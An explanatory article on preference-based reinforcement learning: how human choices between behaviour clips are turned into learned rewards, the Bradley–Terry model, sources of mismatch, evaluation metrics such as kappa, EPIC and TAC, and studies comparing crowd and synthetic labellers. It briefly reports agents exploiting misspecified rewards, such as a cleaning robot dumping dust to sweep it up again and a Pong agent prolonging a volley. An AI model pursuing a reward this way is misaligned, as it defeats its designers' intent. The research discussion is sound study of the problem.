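# How reliably human choices between pairs of behaviours reveal reward in preference-based reinforcement learning

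## What does a choice between two behaviours tell a learning algorithm?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by asking people which of two behaviours they like better. A person, the labeller, watches two short clips of a robot or a game-playing program and picks one. An algorithm uses hundreds or thousands of these choices to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each moment of behaviour a number, and then trains the machine to collect as much of that reward as it can. Because the labeller never writes a rule or states a number, what the algorithm learns about people's wishes depends on the assumptions built into it about why a person picked one clip over the other.

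### States, actions and reward

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk. At each step the world is in some state, such as the positions and velocities of the robot and the object. The robot takes an action, such as a command to its motors, and the world moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A proper state contains enough information that knowing the earlier history wouldn't help predict what happens next. The reward function assigns a number to each step, such as a positive number when the robot gets close to the object and a negative number when it hits an obstacle.

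A policy is the rule by which the robot acts. It gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward on average. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. A state can have high value even when the last step earned no reward, as when a gripper is hovering just above the object and success is near.

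A segment is a short stretch of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a sequence of states and the actions between them, with no reward attached. A segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards that a given reward function would assign along it. This sum excludes rewards from anything that happened before the segment or would have happened after it.

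### Why ask for choices

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation can reward unwanted behaviour. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, cite the standard example of a cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dust it collects, whose best policy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again.

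Even experts struggle to design a reward function when they are given the features and only have to set the weights. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, to match an expert's preferences. Those who worked without a score of how well their weights matched the preferences changed them 50 times on average, and the resulting landers touched down on the pad in 20% of test runs. Those who had the score still made 44 changes on average, and their success rate was 63%. The groups were very small (five and six people).

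In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) tested a hand-written reward for a drone that flies vertical loops. The formula rewarded motion along a circle and penalised drift out of the circle's plane and jerky commands. The person who designed it then compared about a thousand pairs of clips by eye. Excluding ties, the designer's choices agreed with the formula 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the formula, which has no terms for timing or visual impression. With only one labeller, though, it is impossible to tell from this figure how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent choices.

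People can also convey a goal by demonstrating it, but they may be unable to steer an arm with many joints or a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. They may also want a robot to behave differently from how they do. Bıyık cites work suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to be more timid than they are at the wheel. People can score behaviours instead, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A comparison only requires the labeller to recognise the better behaviour. However, each answer carries very little information, just one bit for the whole clip, whereas a demonstration gives an action for every state along the way.

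### The learning loop

Most later methods closely follow the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. It runs as follows.

1. The policy acts in its environment, and the program stores the behaviour. At the start the policy is a randomly initialised neural network.
2. The program draws many candidate pairs of segments, about ten times as many as it will show. Several reward models, each fitted to a different resampling of the past answers, predict the choice for every pair. The program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
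3. A labeller watches the two segments as clips of one to two seconds and answers left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each side. The program drops the pair if the answer is "can't tell".
4. The program fits the reward models to the answers collected so far. Their average is the learned reward.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the learned reward in the place where a given reward would normally stand. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle continues.

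In the real system, these processes run at the same time. Labellers took three to five seconds per answer. After 700 answers, the robots in eight simulated tasks did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 5,500 answers had mixed results on seven Atari games, and the Qbert agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 answers given in less than an hour.

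Asking for choices throughout training matters because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same volley went on and on.

Some recent methods work without a reward model. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) update the policy directly from choices between segments. They prefer segments to whole trajectories because long trajectories, such as hours-long drives, are hard to compare. Their method still needs a formula that turns choices into differences in reward, so it depends on interpreting the choices correctly.

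### From choices to numbers

That formula is the preference model. The usual one takes the partial returns of the two segments, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and gives the probability that the labeller chooses the first:

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The right-hand form is the logistic function. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

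If two segments are worth 3 and 2, the labeller should choose the first with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1/27.5$, or about 73% of the time. Equal segments give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so segments worth 103 and 102 also give 73%. Adding a constant to the reward of every step therefore doesn't change the probabilities, provided the segments are equally long.

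Learning runs this calculation backwards. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which it does by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left(\mu_1 \ln P_1 + \mu_2 \ln P_2\right)$$

The sum runs over all the answers, and $P_2$ is $1-P_1$. If the labeller chose the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. These values are swapped if the labeller chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. For the pair above, with a predicted 73% for the first segment, the loss grows by 0.31 if the labeller picks the first segment and by 1.31 if the labeller picks the second. In the second case, training shifts the learned reward to make that answer more probable.

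A single choice shows which segment a labeller preferred, but not by how much. If 100 labellers judge the same pair and 73 choose the first segment, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of that choice is also 0.73, which means a gap in predicted reward of ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. The algorithm thus infers how much better one segment is from how often people choose the other. If all 100 agree, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice a pair often gets only one answer, so the reward model has to pool evidence from different pairs that contain similar states and actions.

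The sums also don't determine how the reward is spread over the steps. Three steps worth 1 each have the same partial return as three worth 3, 0 and 0. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own method and add penalties for large rewards and for sudden changes between steps. By adding such penalties, the designer selects one of many reward functions that fit the choices.

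### Scale, noise and temperature

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. It does change the predicted choices:

| Rewards multiplied by | Partial returns | Chance of choosing the first | Same effect as a temperature of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 88% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 and 20 | 99.995% | 0.1 |

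A labeller with the rewards in the last row almost never errs on this pair, and one with the rewards in the first row is close to guessing, although both want the same behaviour. The scale of the reward function therefore doubles as an assumption about noise. Some versions of the formula make the assumption explicit by dividing the gap by a temperature $T$:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)/T}}$$

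A temperature near zero describes a labeller who always picks the segment with the higher partial return, and a very high temperature describes one who picks at random. Bıyık multiplies by a "rationality coefficient", equal to $1/T$, instead of dividing by the temperature. Choices alone cannot show whether the rewards are large and judged carelessly or small and judged carefully. For this reason, Knox and colleagues leave the temperature at 1 in most of their work and let the scale of the learned reward account for the noise.

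The logistic curve also implies that people almost never make errors when the gap in reward is large. This is hard to believe, because someone who sometimes presses the wrong key will do so on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the 73% in the example becomes 71%, and the predicted probability of a choice cannot exceed 95%.

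### From recorded states to a click

The formula computes a probability directly from rewards. An actual comparison also involves intermediate stages, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) assigns to the human, the interface and the model. The looping drone of Merk and colleagues illustrates these stages well.

At each step the simulator records 19 numbers describing the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and previous command, plus four for the new command. The program turns 1.25 seconds of this into a video from some viewpoint. The labeller watches two such videos, notices some of what they show and judges which flight is better. The labeller then picks one, declares a tie or answers "I can't tell". The 64 pairs discarded out of 1,064 were the ones that got this last answer. The reward model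 receives the recorded numbers and the labeller's answer, but not the video.

The first possible problem is a perception mismatch, a difference between what the labeller perceives in a segment and what the system recorded. Merk and colleagues report that labellers perceive the shape of the flight path but not the rates of rotation or the energy used, and that the viewpoint affects their choices. In their simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the standard reward functions' penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) because viewers cannot see them. Labellers can also think they see something that did not happen, such as a robot hand grasping an object when the hand is only in front of it.

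Even a labeller who has seen everything may choose between clips in a different way from the one the preference model assumes, which is called a choice-rule mismatch. In the usual model, people add up the reward over each clip and make errors according to a logistic curve. But Christiano and colleagues told labellers judging the one-legged robot to put movement to the right first and consider height only if the two clips were roughly tied on that. A labeller who follows these instructions will never accept less distance in exchange for more height, whereas in a weighted sum enough height makes up for lost distance. Knox and colleagues propose that people depart from the usual model in another way, by responding to regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

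Lastly, the reward model has to be able to express what the labeller cared about. According to Bobu and colleagues, a person evaluates behaviour using a mental summary of what matters in it, but the robot interprets the answer as if it were based on the robot's own summary. A representation mismatch is a difference between the features the labeller cares about and those the reward model can express or has learned. In the experiment of Nayak and colleagues, people compared the routes of a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "smoothness" or "safe clearance". The reward model scores each step from a list of features such as progress, distance to the goal and smallest distance to an obstacle. It can learn a preference for smooth driving only if some feature of the single step reflects smoothness.

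If the model takes raw images as input, as it did in Christiano and colleagues' work on Atari games, nobody has to list the features in advance. But the model then has to learn which features are relevant from a few thousand answers, and it may instead learn one that is only correlated with them.

The stored data contain only two segments and an answer, so they don't show where a mismatch arose. In the earlier example of segments worth 3 and 2, if 2 of the first segment's 3 points come from something the video does not show, the labeller in effect compares 1 with 2 and chooses the first segment 27% of the time instead of 73%. An algorithm that fits these choices will estimate that the first segment is worse by 1, and more answers of the same kind will only make that estimate more certain. Random slips do less damage. They pull the percentage towards 50 and shrink the estimated gap, but the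 better segment still gets the higher estimate as long as labellers answer at random only part of the time.

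## How can one test whether the choices reveal the right reward?

Researchers cannot observe a labeller's reward function directly. To check whether an algorithm has inferred it correctly, they need something else to compare the result with, and every option has drawbacks.

### Stand-ins for the labeller's reward

An experimenter can remove the uncertainty about what people want by teaching them a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught subjects to drive a van around a grid map. Subjects earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move lost them 1 point on a road or 2 on brick, and a cell could also hold a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). Subjects learned these values by driving on practice maps, then compared pairs of short routes. The learning algorithm received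 only their answers, as in the earlier study by Knox and colleagues. The experimenters then used the taught reward to judge both the answers and the learned reward.

If people's choices don't fit the reward they were taught, we can attribute the mismatch to what they saw or how they chose only if they had learned the reward, and many hadn't. In two of the experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 19 out of 49 and 33 out of 60 subjects, who had either failed a quiz on the rules or preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The second criterion excludes people because of a choice they made, and choices are what the experiment measures, so the remaining subjects probably look more reliable than the full group. The design also tests only whether people can apply a reward they were given, not whether their choices would reveal what they themselves want.

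Many simulated tasks come with a hand-written reward, so researchers can compare labellers' answers with it without any teaching. But when the two disagree, either the labeller or the formula may be wrong, as with the drone designer. The same doubt applies to crowd workers' agreement with such rewards. Researchers often replace people with a synthetic labeller, a program that answers from a known reward function. This removes the doubt, but the experiment then tests only the learning algorithm.

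Asking several people about the same pair, or one person twice, requires no reference reward at all. Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who guess will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the chance that two randomly chosen labellers gave the same answer to the same question, averaged over the questions. $\bar P_e$ is the chance that they would agree if everyone answered at random, with "left" and "right" as common as in the data. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for guessing. A low value may mean labellers are careless or want different things. A high value doesn't rule out a shared mistake, since a misleading camera angle can fool everyone in the same way. Asking one person the same question twice removes differences in taste between people, but the person may remember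 their first answer, and their answers will also agree if they misread the behaviour the same way both times.

Finally, researchers can train a policy on the learned reward and judge what it does. If they know the ground-truth reward, they can compute a normalised return:

$$\frac{V^{\pi} - V^{U}}{V^{*} - V^{U}}$$

Normalised return places the trained policy's average return on a scale where a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. If the trained policy averages 44, the random policy 20 and the optimal policy 50, the normalised return is 0.8. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call anything above 0.9 near-optimal. Without a ground-truth reward, researchers have to count successes or watch the behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that this takes a lot of resources and that designers end up fitting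 the reward to one training algorithm and one environment.

Good behaviour doesn't guarantee a good reward either. The policy and the reward model usually develop together, but in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. The task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a synthetic labeller. The more training the original policy received between rounds of questions, the better it ran and the worse the new policies did. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the stronger policy produced almost only clips of good running, so the reward model never learned to guide an untrained policy. The labeller made only the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so human misjudgement can't explain the failure.

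### One set of answers, several scores

Given a known reward function, the noiseless version of the preference model predicts that the labeller always picks the segment with the higher partial return (or the lower regret, if the model uses regret). Its accuracy is the share of choices it predicts correctly. If a labeller answers ten comparisons without declaring a tie and the model predicts eight of them correctly, its accuracy is 80%. Kendall's rank correlation subtracts the incorrect predictions from the correct ones and divides by the total, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, it is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 instead of 50%.

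Cross-entropy also takes account of the size of the gaps. It is the training loss averaged over the answers, but with the known reward in place of the learned one. A model that predicts 50% every time scores ln 2, or 0.69, and lower is better. Let five of the ten pairs have a gap of 0.2 in partial return and the other five a gap of 3:

| Where the labeller goes against the reward | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Cross-entropy |
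|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs with a gap of 0.2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Two pairs with a gap of 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a careful labeller will sometimes choose against the reward on close pairs. On a wide pair, each such choice has only a 5% chance, so two of them are enough to make the known reward a worse predictor than a coin. This is partly because of the reward's scale, which is arbitrary, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiply the reward by a range of constants and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Here that changes the two figures to 0.34 and 0.68, so the second set of answers is still barely more predictable than coin flips.

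Suppose two more people answer the same ten questions, and all three labellers agree on six and split two to one on four. A unanimous question counts as 1 and a split one as 1/3, because only one of the three pairs of labellers agrees. The average, $\bar P$, is therefore 0.73. If "left" and "right" each received half of the 30 answers, chance agreement, $\bar P_e$, is 0.5 and kappa is 0.47. This calculation doesn't use the known reward, so a question counts as perfect agreement even if all three labellers choose against that reward.

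### Distances between reward functions

An experimenter who knows the ground-truth reward can also compare the learned reward with it directly, without labellers or policies. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Rescaling a reward, for example, doesn't change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Shaping adds $\Phi$ when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the best policy stays the same.

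The distance known as EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, for which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives this formula:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\right]$$

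The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. For a shaping term, the expectation is $\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the term. The EPIC distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two standard forms. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.45 for 0.6 and 1 for −1. It is a pseudometric, which means that two different functions can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this property is desirable here.

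*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found in experiments that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the ground truth predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. However, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC evaluates the learned reward on randomly drawn inputs unlike any in its training data, where its output may be very inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) defines a broader family of distances that standardise the rewards and divide them by their size before comparing them. All of these distances require the ground-truth reward, which is unavailable with a real labeller.

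### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in their 2025 paper, needs only a person's choices. It is Kendall's rank correlation in a version that allows for ties:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. If the reward function had tied one of the two mismatched pairs in the ten-pair example, TAC would have been 0.74 instead of 0.6.

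Their example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, which ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. Someone with that preference agrees with the reward function's ranking on the other five of the six possible comparisons, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

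Potential shaping leaves TAC unchanged if all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states and continue indefinitely. Over a short segment, the shaping terms cancel except at the two ends, so shaping can change the ranking of segments that start or end in different states. TAC also treats the choices as correct. If labellers misread the clips, a reward function that reproduces their mistakes gets a score of 1. To test whether the model represents behaviour as the labeller does, one has to ask the labeller other questions, such as which behaviours look alike.

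In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC scores. A program produced the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories behind those scores by counting the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. The result therefore shows how useful an accurate ranking is, but it doesn't show that people can supply one.

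The TAC score also helped practitioners set reward weights in the 2026 Lunar Lander study, which used human choices. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips, without seeing any numbers, and picked the better flight in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and the return their own weights gave each clip, and one group also saw the TAC score. Muslimani and colleagues then trained five agents on each participant's final weights and tested them on 125 landings.

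To spare people the tuning, Muslimani and colleagues also built a version that an algorithm can maximise. TAC itself only counts pairs, so it gives no hint about which way to nudge a weight. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } y \tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G)$$

$\Delta G$ is the difference in return between the two trajectories, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first, −1 if they preferred the second, and 0 for a tie. As $\alpha$ grows, the curve approaches a step, and Soft-TAC approaches TAC if there are no ties. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$.

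In practice, Soft-TAC and cross-entropy differ in how they treat answers that contradict the model. If the model scores two behaviours 3 points apart in the opposite order to the human's choice, the gradient on that gap has a size of 0.95 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under Soft-TAC. The answer therefore has almost no effect under Soft-TAC. This helps if the answer was a slip, but a correct answer that the model had badly mispredicted would also have almost no effect.

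In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards that Soft-TAC learned from all 148 human choices landed on the pad 72% of the time, compared with 60% for cross-entropy. Five runs of each are too few to tell the two methods apart (p = 0.63). Agents trained on the game's default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

The clearer differences came from Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. For solo laps, a program preferred whichever recorded trajectory had the shorter lap time, which produced 1,429 labels. The algorithm learned a single weight, on progress along the track:

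| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap time | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7.0 | 270.0 s | 2 |
| Default | 1.0 | 275.7 s | 18 |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.5 s | 38 |

With cross-entropy loss, a minority of labels that the model couldn't fit cancelled out the rest and kept the weight low. This is good evidence about the loss function, but the labels came from a synthetic labeller.

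For races against 19 opponents, experts watched videos and ranked each car's races from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. When the labels favoured aggression, Soft-TAC and cross-entropy both reduced the collision penalty to about zero, but Soft-TAC gave overtaking a weight of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for cross-entropy. Soft-TAC's agents hit other cars and left the track more often, but finished no worse. When the labels favoured timidity, its agents did both less often and overtook less. The learned rewards moved driving in the intended direction, but this was a fairly undemanding test, with only two weights to learn and a few training runs.

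### High agreement, bad policy

Accuracy and TAC average over whichever pairs the experimenter drew, while training searches for the behaviour with the highest reward. One wrongly ranked pair can therefore lead training to select the wrong behaviour. Suppose the self-driving car has at most a 90% chance of arriving safely. If the reward function ranks five of six pairs correctly but is wrong about whether the car should set off, the car will learn to make the wrong choice despite the high accuracy.

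The Lunar Lander scores show the same looseness. The four participants whose weights scored 0.61 or less got no landings on the pad, and the three who scored 0.75 or more got between 60% and 100%. In between, scores of 0.62, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.73 went with landing rates of 100%, 99%, 0% and 17%. Two of these participants had chosen very similar weights:

| Weight on | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
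| Change in distance to the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine, per step of use | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine, per step of use | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **TAC** | **0.68** | **0.62** |
| **Landings on the pad** | **0%** | **100%** |

The penalty for using the engines is a plausible cause, although nobody has tested this. The expert preferred flights that saved fuel, so the penalty may have helped reward A match more of the choices. But 200 steps of main-engine use would subtract 20 points, twice the reward for landing.

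The participant who scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward gives any two failed flights the same score, which lowers TAC less than ranking them in the wrong order would. But an agent that starts out crashing gets zero for every attempt, so it has very little to learn from.

Testing on held-out choices also can't reveal errors in states that no clip shows. McKinney and colleagues built a small world of two rooms in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the clips rarely showed the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any in the inner one. Some new policies trained on that model earned almost no true reward. Held-out pairs from the same clips would rarely have shown the outer room either. When McKinney and colleagues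 averaged five reward models instead of using one, the spurious rewards shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

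## How often do people's choices match a reference reward and each other?

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) measured how well people agree with a known reward and with one another. They had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated two-legged walker learning to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart, the crowd judged 200 pairs per task. Participants read a description of the task and answered left, right, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

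For comparison, a synthetic labeller always picked the clip with the higher partial return under the benchmark's own reward. One set of policies was trained on the crowd's labels and another on the synthetic labels, with 100 labelled pairs per round. A third set was trained directly on the benchmark reward. Labelling stopped after 190,000 steps, but training continued to 500,000.

Metcalf and colleagues divide each policy's return by the return of the policy trained directly on the benchmark reward at the same stage. A score of 1 means the two returns are equal, and a policy that acts at random doesn't necessarily score 0.

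| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and synthetic labels match, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after the first round, crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after the first round, synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score up to the last round, crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average score up to the last round, synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average score after the last round, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
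| Average score after the last round, synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The match rates understate how well the crowd agreed with the synthetic labeller. The crowd sometimes declared a tie and the synthetic labeller never did, so every tie counted as a mismatch.

The rates also describe the majority vote of 50 people, which is far more reliable than one person's answer, so an ordinary project with one answer per pair would have much noisier labels. Suppose each person picks the better clip two times out of three and nobody uses the other answers. Kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between people, would be only 0.11, but the majority would pick the better clip about 99% of the time. Voting removes random slips like these, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most people share.

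Metcalf and colleagues conclude from the running task that a learned reward can work well even when human and synthetic labels don't match closely. The evidence for this is weak, because the score is relative to a policy trained on the true reward. Running takes a long time to learn even from the true reward, so that policy had probably made little progress by then, and almost any policy would have scored close to 1.

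### The first round and the role of ties

After the first round, the crowd's labels had produced a better policy than the synthetic labels in all three tasks. The walker had explored without any task reward until then, so both labellers judged the same pairs, and a difference in the clips can't explain the result. Metcalf and colleagues attribute it to the crowd's ties. The early clips show mostly random movement, and the crowd often had a weak preference or none, while the synthetic labeller picks a winner in every pair, however small the difference in return.

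This is plausible, since a tie trains the reward model to predict similar returns for the two clips, while a forced choice trains it to predict a higher return for one of them. But the two sets of labels also disagreed about which clip was better in some pairs, so either the ties or these disagreements could have produced the better policies. One could isolate the effect of the ties by letting the synthetic labeller declare a tie when the returns are close, or by removing the tied pairs from the crowd's data. Metcalf and colleagues report neither test.

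### Why did agreement rise as the crowd's policies fell behind?

Kappa across the three tasks was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. After the last round, the policies trained on the crowd's labels fell behind those trained on synthetic labels, even though the crowd's labels had become more consistent. The table shows that the crowd's policies didn't get worse, but the policies trained on synthetic labels improved more, especially at standing.

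Metcalf and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people find it harder to guide the walker once its behaviour is close to the target. But they also take the rising agreement and falling number of ties as a sign that choosing became easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. These explanations seem to conflict, unless people found it easy to choose but used a different standard from the benchmark's.

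The standing task gives some support to that last possibility. By the later rounds, people agreed with each other more about standing than about walking or running. But over all of training, their labels matched the synthetic ones least often on standing, which also had by far the largest gap in final scores (0.61 against 0.96). We would expect this pattern if people shared an idea of good standing that differed from the formula's. The study also used the benchmark reward to compute the final scores, which favours labels based on that same reward. A policy that people liked better could still have scored lower, and the study did not ask people to compare the finished policies.

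In the walking task, the benchmark reward only loosely matches walking. Metcalf and colleagues note that the "walk" learned from the crowd's labels was a run, with both feet off the ground at once. The benchmark reward wouldn't have penalised the running, because it doesn't penalise speeds above the target of one metre per second, as Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Residual Reward Models*.

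People's standards may also change during training. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), labellers compared videos of a robot folding shorts and named their own criteria. As the robot improved, they paid less attention to the overall fold and more to wrinkles and final alignment. Nobody has checked whether the crowd judging the walker did something similar, but if it did, a single fixed reward function would have fitted its early and late answers poorly, even if people agreed with each other at every stage.

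The design of the experiment leaves other explanations open:

- After the first round, each policy produced its own clips, so the crowd and the synthetic labeller were no longer judging the same pairs. The late gap could come from the answers, from the clips or from the effects of earlier rounds.
- The gap opened once the labels had stopped. For the remaining 310,000 steps, the policies were maximising a learned reward that nobody was correcting any more, and small errors in it had time to matter.
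- The ten crowd-trained runs per task used random halves of the same 200 labelled pairs in each round. The small spread between runs (a standard deviation of 0.03) therefore doesn't show how much the result would vary with a new crowd.

Metcalf and colleagues worked out how the synthetic labeller would have answered the late pairs shown to the crowd. The crowd's answers matched the synthetic ones less often in the last two rounds for walking but slightly more often for standing and running, so the match rate doesn't explain why the gap was largest for standing. Training a second reward model on those synthetic answers would have separated the effect of the answers from the effect of the clips.

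They also tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs that people agree on. Using the first round's labels, they trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs or the 100 pairs with the least:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The random selection did better at standing and walking, and the difference for running was within the variation between runs. One possible reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, which leaves the reward model without examples of finer differences. However, the selections weren't very distinct. Only 173 pairs were usable, so at least 27 were in both the top and the bottom hundred, and only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement. The test also provides no evidence about the later rounds,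 when agreement was much higher.

### Do human labels train worse policies than synthetic ones?

Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels in 2017. In their simulated robot tasks, reaching the same result took between one and two times as many human labels as synthetic ones. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. They suggest three causes: labelling errors, inconsistency between the contractors who shared a run, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. They didn't separate these causes, and each human result comes from a single training run.

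People did better than the synthetic labeller in two tasks. The instructions for the four-legged Ant robot asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved useful. In the driving game Enduro, a program exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's own reward gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Their choices worked better for training than the reference reward did, so choices that differ from that reward aren't always mistakes.

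Later comparisons have gone both ways. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 crowd workers with no robotics experience to label clips from existing recordings, and trained policies on the recordings alone. With one standard algorithm and a simple reward network, the average scores were as follows (0 is a random policy and 100 an expert):

| Tasks | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
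|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 53.5 | 49.3 |

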